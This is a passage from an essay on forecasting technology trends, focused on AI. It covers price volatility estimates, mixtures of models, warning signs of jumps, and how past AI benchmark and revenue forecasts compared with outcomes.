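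The error grows if the forecaster also estimates the drift from that reading, because a reading that is too high raises both the starting point and the slope. This multiplies the variance from the reading by (1 + τ/m)². With two years of data (m = 2) and a forecast one year ahead (τ = 1), that variance rises from 0.41 to 0.93.

The meaning of the measure can also change. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. According to Newsroom America, the main doubt is how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to work where success is vague or slow to confirm. Forecasts of AI's general usefulness that use the time horizon need to allow for the difference between these two kinds of work, but the trend line doesn't show how large it is.

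Forecasting questions also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a change in what is measured or who measures it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews forecasts of AI benchmark scores and other results that the website AI Digest collected for 2025. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question was never resolved. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, changed in July. On FrontierMath, forecasters started from OpenAI's figure of about 25% for its o3 model, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

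A forecaster can protect against some of this by naming the test version and the organisation that will run it. Stating a probability that the measure will stop working before the forecast date also helps. That probability should rise as scores approach the top of the scale, when progress may be fastest.

### A price that falls 13-fold a year

There are too few data on AI prices to estimate their volatility directly. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, a drift of −2.56, but they have only about three good years of figures. Farmer and Lafond's line across technologies, K = 0.02 − 0.76μ, can be used instead, and it gives a volatility of 1.97, or a factor of about 7 either way after one year. The one-standard-deviation range then runs from a price fall of less than twofold to one of more than 90-fold.

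This extrapolates far beyond the data, since the fastest of Farmer and Lafond's 53 series, DNA sequencing, had a drift of −0.84, a third as steep as AI's. They also fitted a curve to the logarithms of volatility and drift, K = e^(−0.68) × (−μ)^0.72, which describes the same technologies almost as well. For AI it gives a volatility of about 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 either way.

| Fit | Volatility at a 13-fold yearly fall | Factor either way after a year | Fall in price, one-standard-deviation range |
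|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.97 | 7.2 | 1.8-fold to 94-fold |
| Logarithmic | 1.00 | 2.7 | 4.8-fold to 35-fold |

The standard error of the straight line's slope is only 0.04, which would put the volatility within about 0.1 of 1.97. But the standard error measures how well the line fits technologies that improve more slowly. It doesn't show whether the line still holds for a technology improving three times as fast as the fastest of them. The gap between the two fits is a better guide to that.

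A bell curve with a volatility of 2 also implies that the price of a given score would rise in about one year in ten. Such rises should be rare, because older cheap models usually stay on sale. If AI prices are that volatile, the surprises must be mostly very large falls, which is another reason to use a one-sided tail. For a practical forecast, a volatility near 1 plus a separate jump layer seems more defensible than a bell curve with a volatility of 2.

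### Averaging models and using past errors

A forecaster can average several models instead of adding layers to one. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as better than the rest. Giving each model a weight is reasonable when nobody can pick the best one in advance.

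Averaging the models widens the forecast, because the variance of the mixture is the average of the models' own variances plus the variance of their central forecasts. For example, if growth in spending slowed to 1.5-fold a year, AI prices would fall about twofold in a year under a model in which spending drives them, and 13-fold under one in which calendar time does. With equal weights, the gap between these forecasts alone adds 0.8 to the variance after one year. The midpoint is a fivefold fall, which neither model predicts, so the forecaster should report both peaks rather than their average.

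Keeping the models separate also limits the damage from a bad one. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the number of scientific papers in different technical fields. For most fields, S-curves did about as well as ARIMA, a family of simple time-series models that includes the random walk. But for a minority of emerging technologies, the S-curves' percentage error was about a hundred times larger. Including such a forecast in a simple average could ruin the average, while in a mixture a model with a weight of 10% can distort only a tenth of the probability.

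The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its original model started from METR's time horizon and predicted when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a later version that combines separate methods in a weighted mixture. But a mixture covers only the possibilities that its models contain. If they all extend the same smooth record, none will predict a jump, so at least one has to include jumps.

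A forecaster can avoid some of these assumptions by taking the range directly from the errors that the same method made at the same horizon. These errors should come from real or simulated forecasts. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals were too narrow because they were based on the errors left over from fitting past data. But rare jumps seldom appear in a short list of errors. Thirty years of data contain only three separate decades, so if jumps occur at a rate of 1% a year, there is a 74% chance that none of the three contains one. Pooling many technologies helps if they are similar enough to learn from.

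### Watching for methods from other fields

With early warnings, a forecaster can lengthen the tail of the forecast only when there are signs of a possible jump. In genome sequencing, shale gas, protein structure and reasoning models, the crucial methods were public before they changed the trend. Glavackij and colleagues cite an estimate that trends appear in scientific papers four to five years before they appear in patents, and nine years before web searches and news. Reasoning models changed the trend only about two years after their methods became public, so annual patent counts would have been little use.

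A warning sign also has to be rare in years without a jump. Suppose the yearly chance of a jump is 1%, and that a promising method from a neighbouring field appears before 60% of jumps but also in 10% of years without one. After such a method appears, the chance of a jump rises to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.099), or about 6%. The forecaster should raise the forecast probability of a jump almost sixfold, but 94% of these warnings will be false. Signs closer to the result are better, such as a new method that has already worked on a small version of the problem, or a cost that is near the price at which buyers would switch.

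METR tested the value of possible warning signs in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. It then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, and the median probability rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Learning that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, would not have changed their forecasts much, because many already expected AI to do so by 2027. AI did so in 2025, when the top score reached 1.13 on a scale where human experts score 1.

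### How forecasts of AI turned out

Expert judgement can in principle include information that no curve contains, such as a new method that has not yet affected the recorded data. Farmer and Lafond note that experts may follow one another or have an interest in the outcome, and recommend using expert judgement and curves side by side. Several forecasting exercises now show how wide the experts' ranges should have been.

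The AI Digest survey had 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Some also gave an 80% interval for each question, a range that should contain the outcome four times in five.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
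| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. (Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld score from 66.3%, so the share for that question may be out of date.) The intervals were well calibrated overall, but this is weaker evidence than 906 independent forecasts would provide, because everyone was forecasting the same seven numbers and a surprise in one number affects every forecast of it.

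Forecasters missed revenue by the most. Many assumed it would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even threefold growth from the correct figure would have reached only $19.2 billion.

Seeing a jump on the FrontierMath benchmark made forecasters much more accurate, though they over-corrected slightly. Within a month of the benchmark's release, o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

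According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Three of the project's staff, who expect fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st among about 400 forecasters, though two of them did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

Longer forecasts did much worse. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

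| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One underestimate of language models would produce all four of these misses, so they are not independent. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A tail on the fast side would not have improved their hydrogen forecasts, which needed a layer for stalled progress.

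Taking the median of many people's forecasts in the tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Trend extrapolation is hard to beat on average, but it fails completely on a few questions, and the average does not show this.

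Forecasts for 2026 were again mostly too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In April and May, when the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, it asked what the record would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months from the start of the survey, the old long-run rate.

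In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of such forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted a record of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did. The record reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

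Todd's explanation is a change in slope. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. This repeats the midpoint error, because neither trend implied the halfway value. If he had kept both trends in a mixture, he would have seen more clearly which one each new result supported.

Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress towards superhuman AI, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. Other forecasts were close. One from early 2026 put the year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 169, and Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on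 software engineering*. The index had been rising at a steady rate, so the score was not very surprising.

Overall, the misses for AI were larger and more common on the fast side, which supports giving AI forecasts a longer tail on that side. One-year benchmark forecasts needed only modest widening, but three-year forecasts and revenue forecasts needed much more.

AI systems may soon supplement the panels. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would do now. Many of the benchmark's questions come from economic and other time series in which large jumps are rare, so a good score is weak evidence that a system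 can anticipate one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers now need to learn how this skill declines on less familiar questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened first. Early warnings depend on such conditional forecasts. Cheap AI forecasters could at least repeat them every week, which would be too expensive with a panel of people.

### Are such wide forecasts any use?

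A forecast that allows for every outcome is sometimes useless for making decisions. The gas-price forecast from 2005, with a range from about $1 to $450, would not have helped a power company decide what to build. A forecaster can also choose a wide range just to avoid being wrong.

The objection is much weaker against a mixture than against a wide bell curve. The mixture in the worked example gives a 72% chance that the cost is within a factor of two of the trend, and it keeps the other possibility separate. Farmer and Lafond argue that planning needs probabilities, and that a single number can be dangerous if people take it too seriously when uncertainty is large.

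Most decisions depend on one part of the range. Suppose a company is about to sign a ten-year contract to buy a product at prices that follow the trend. It would lose $50 million if the market price fell to a tenth of the trend, and an exit clause costs $1 million. The clause is worth buying if the chance of such a fall is above 2%. That chance is 0.001% under the narrow bell curve, 0.6% under the wider one and 5% under the mixture, so the clause is worth buying only under the mixture.

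The answer depends on λ. At a jump rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a tenfold fall is only about 0.5%, and the company should save its money. The recommendation changes at a rate of about 0.4% a year, which is within the range that the historical surveys support. The company therefore only needs to judge whether jumps in this technology come more often than once in 250 years, and doesn't need an exact price forecast. It can also negotiate a review after two years, when it may know whether a method from another field has started to work.
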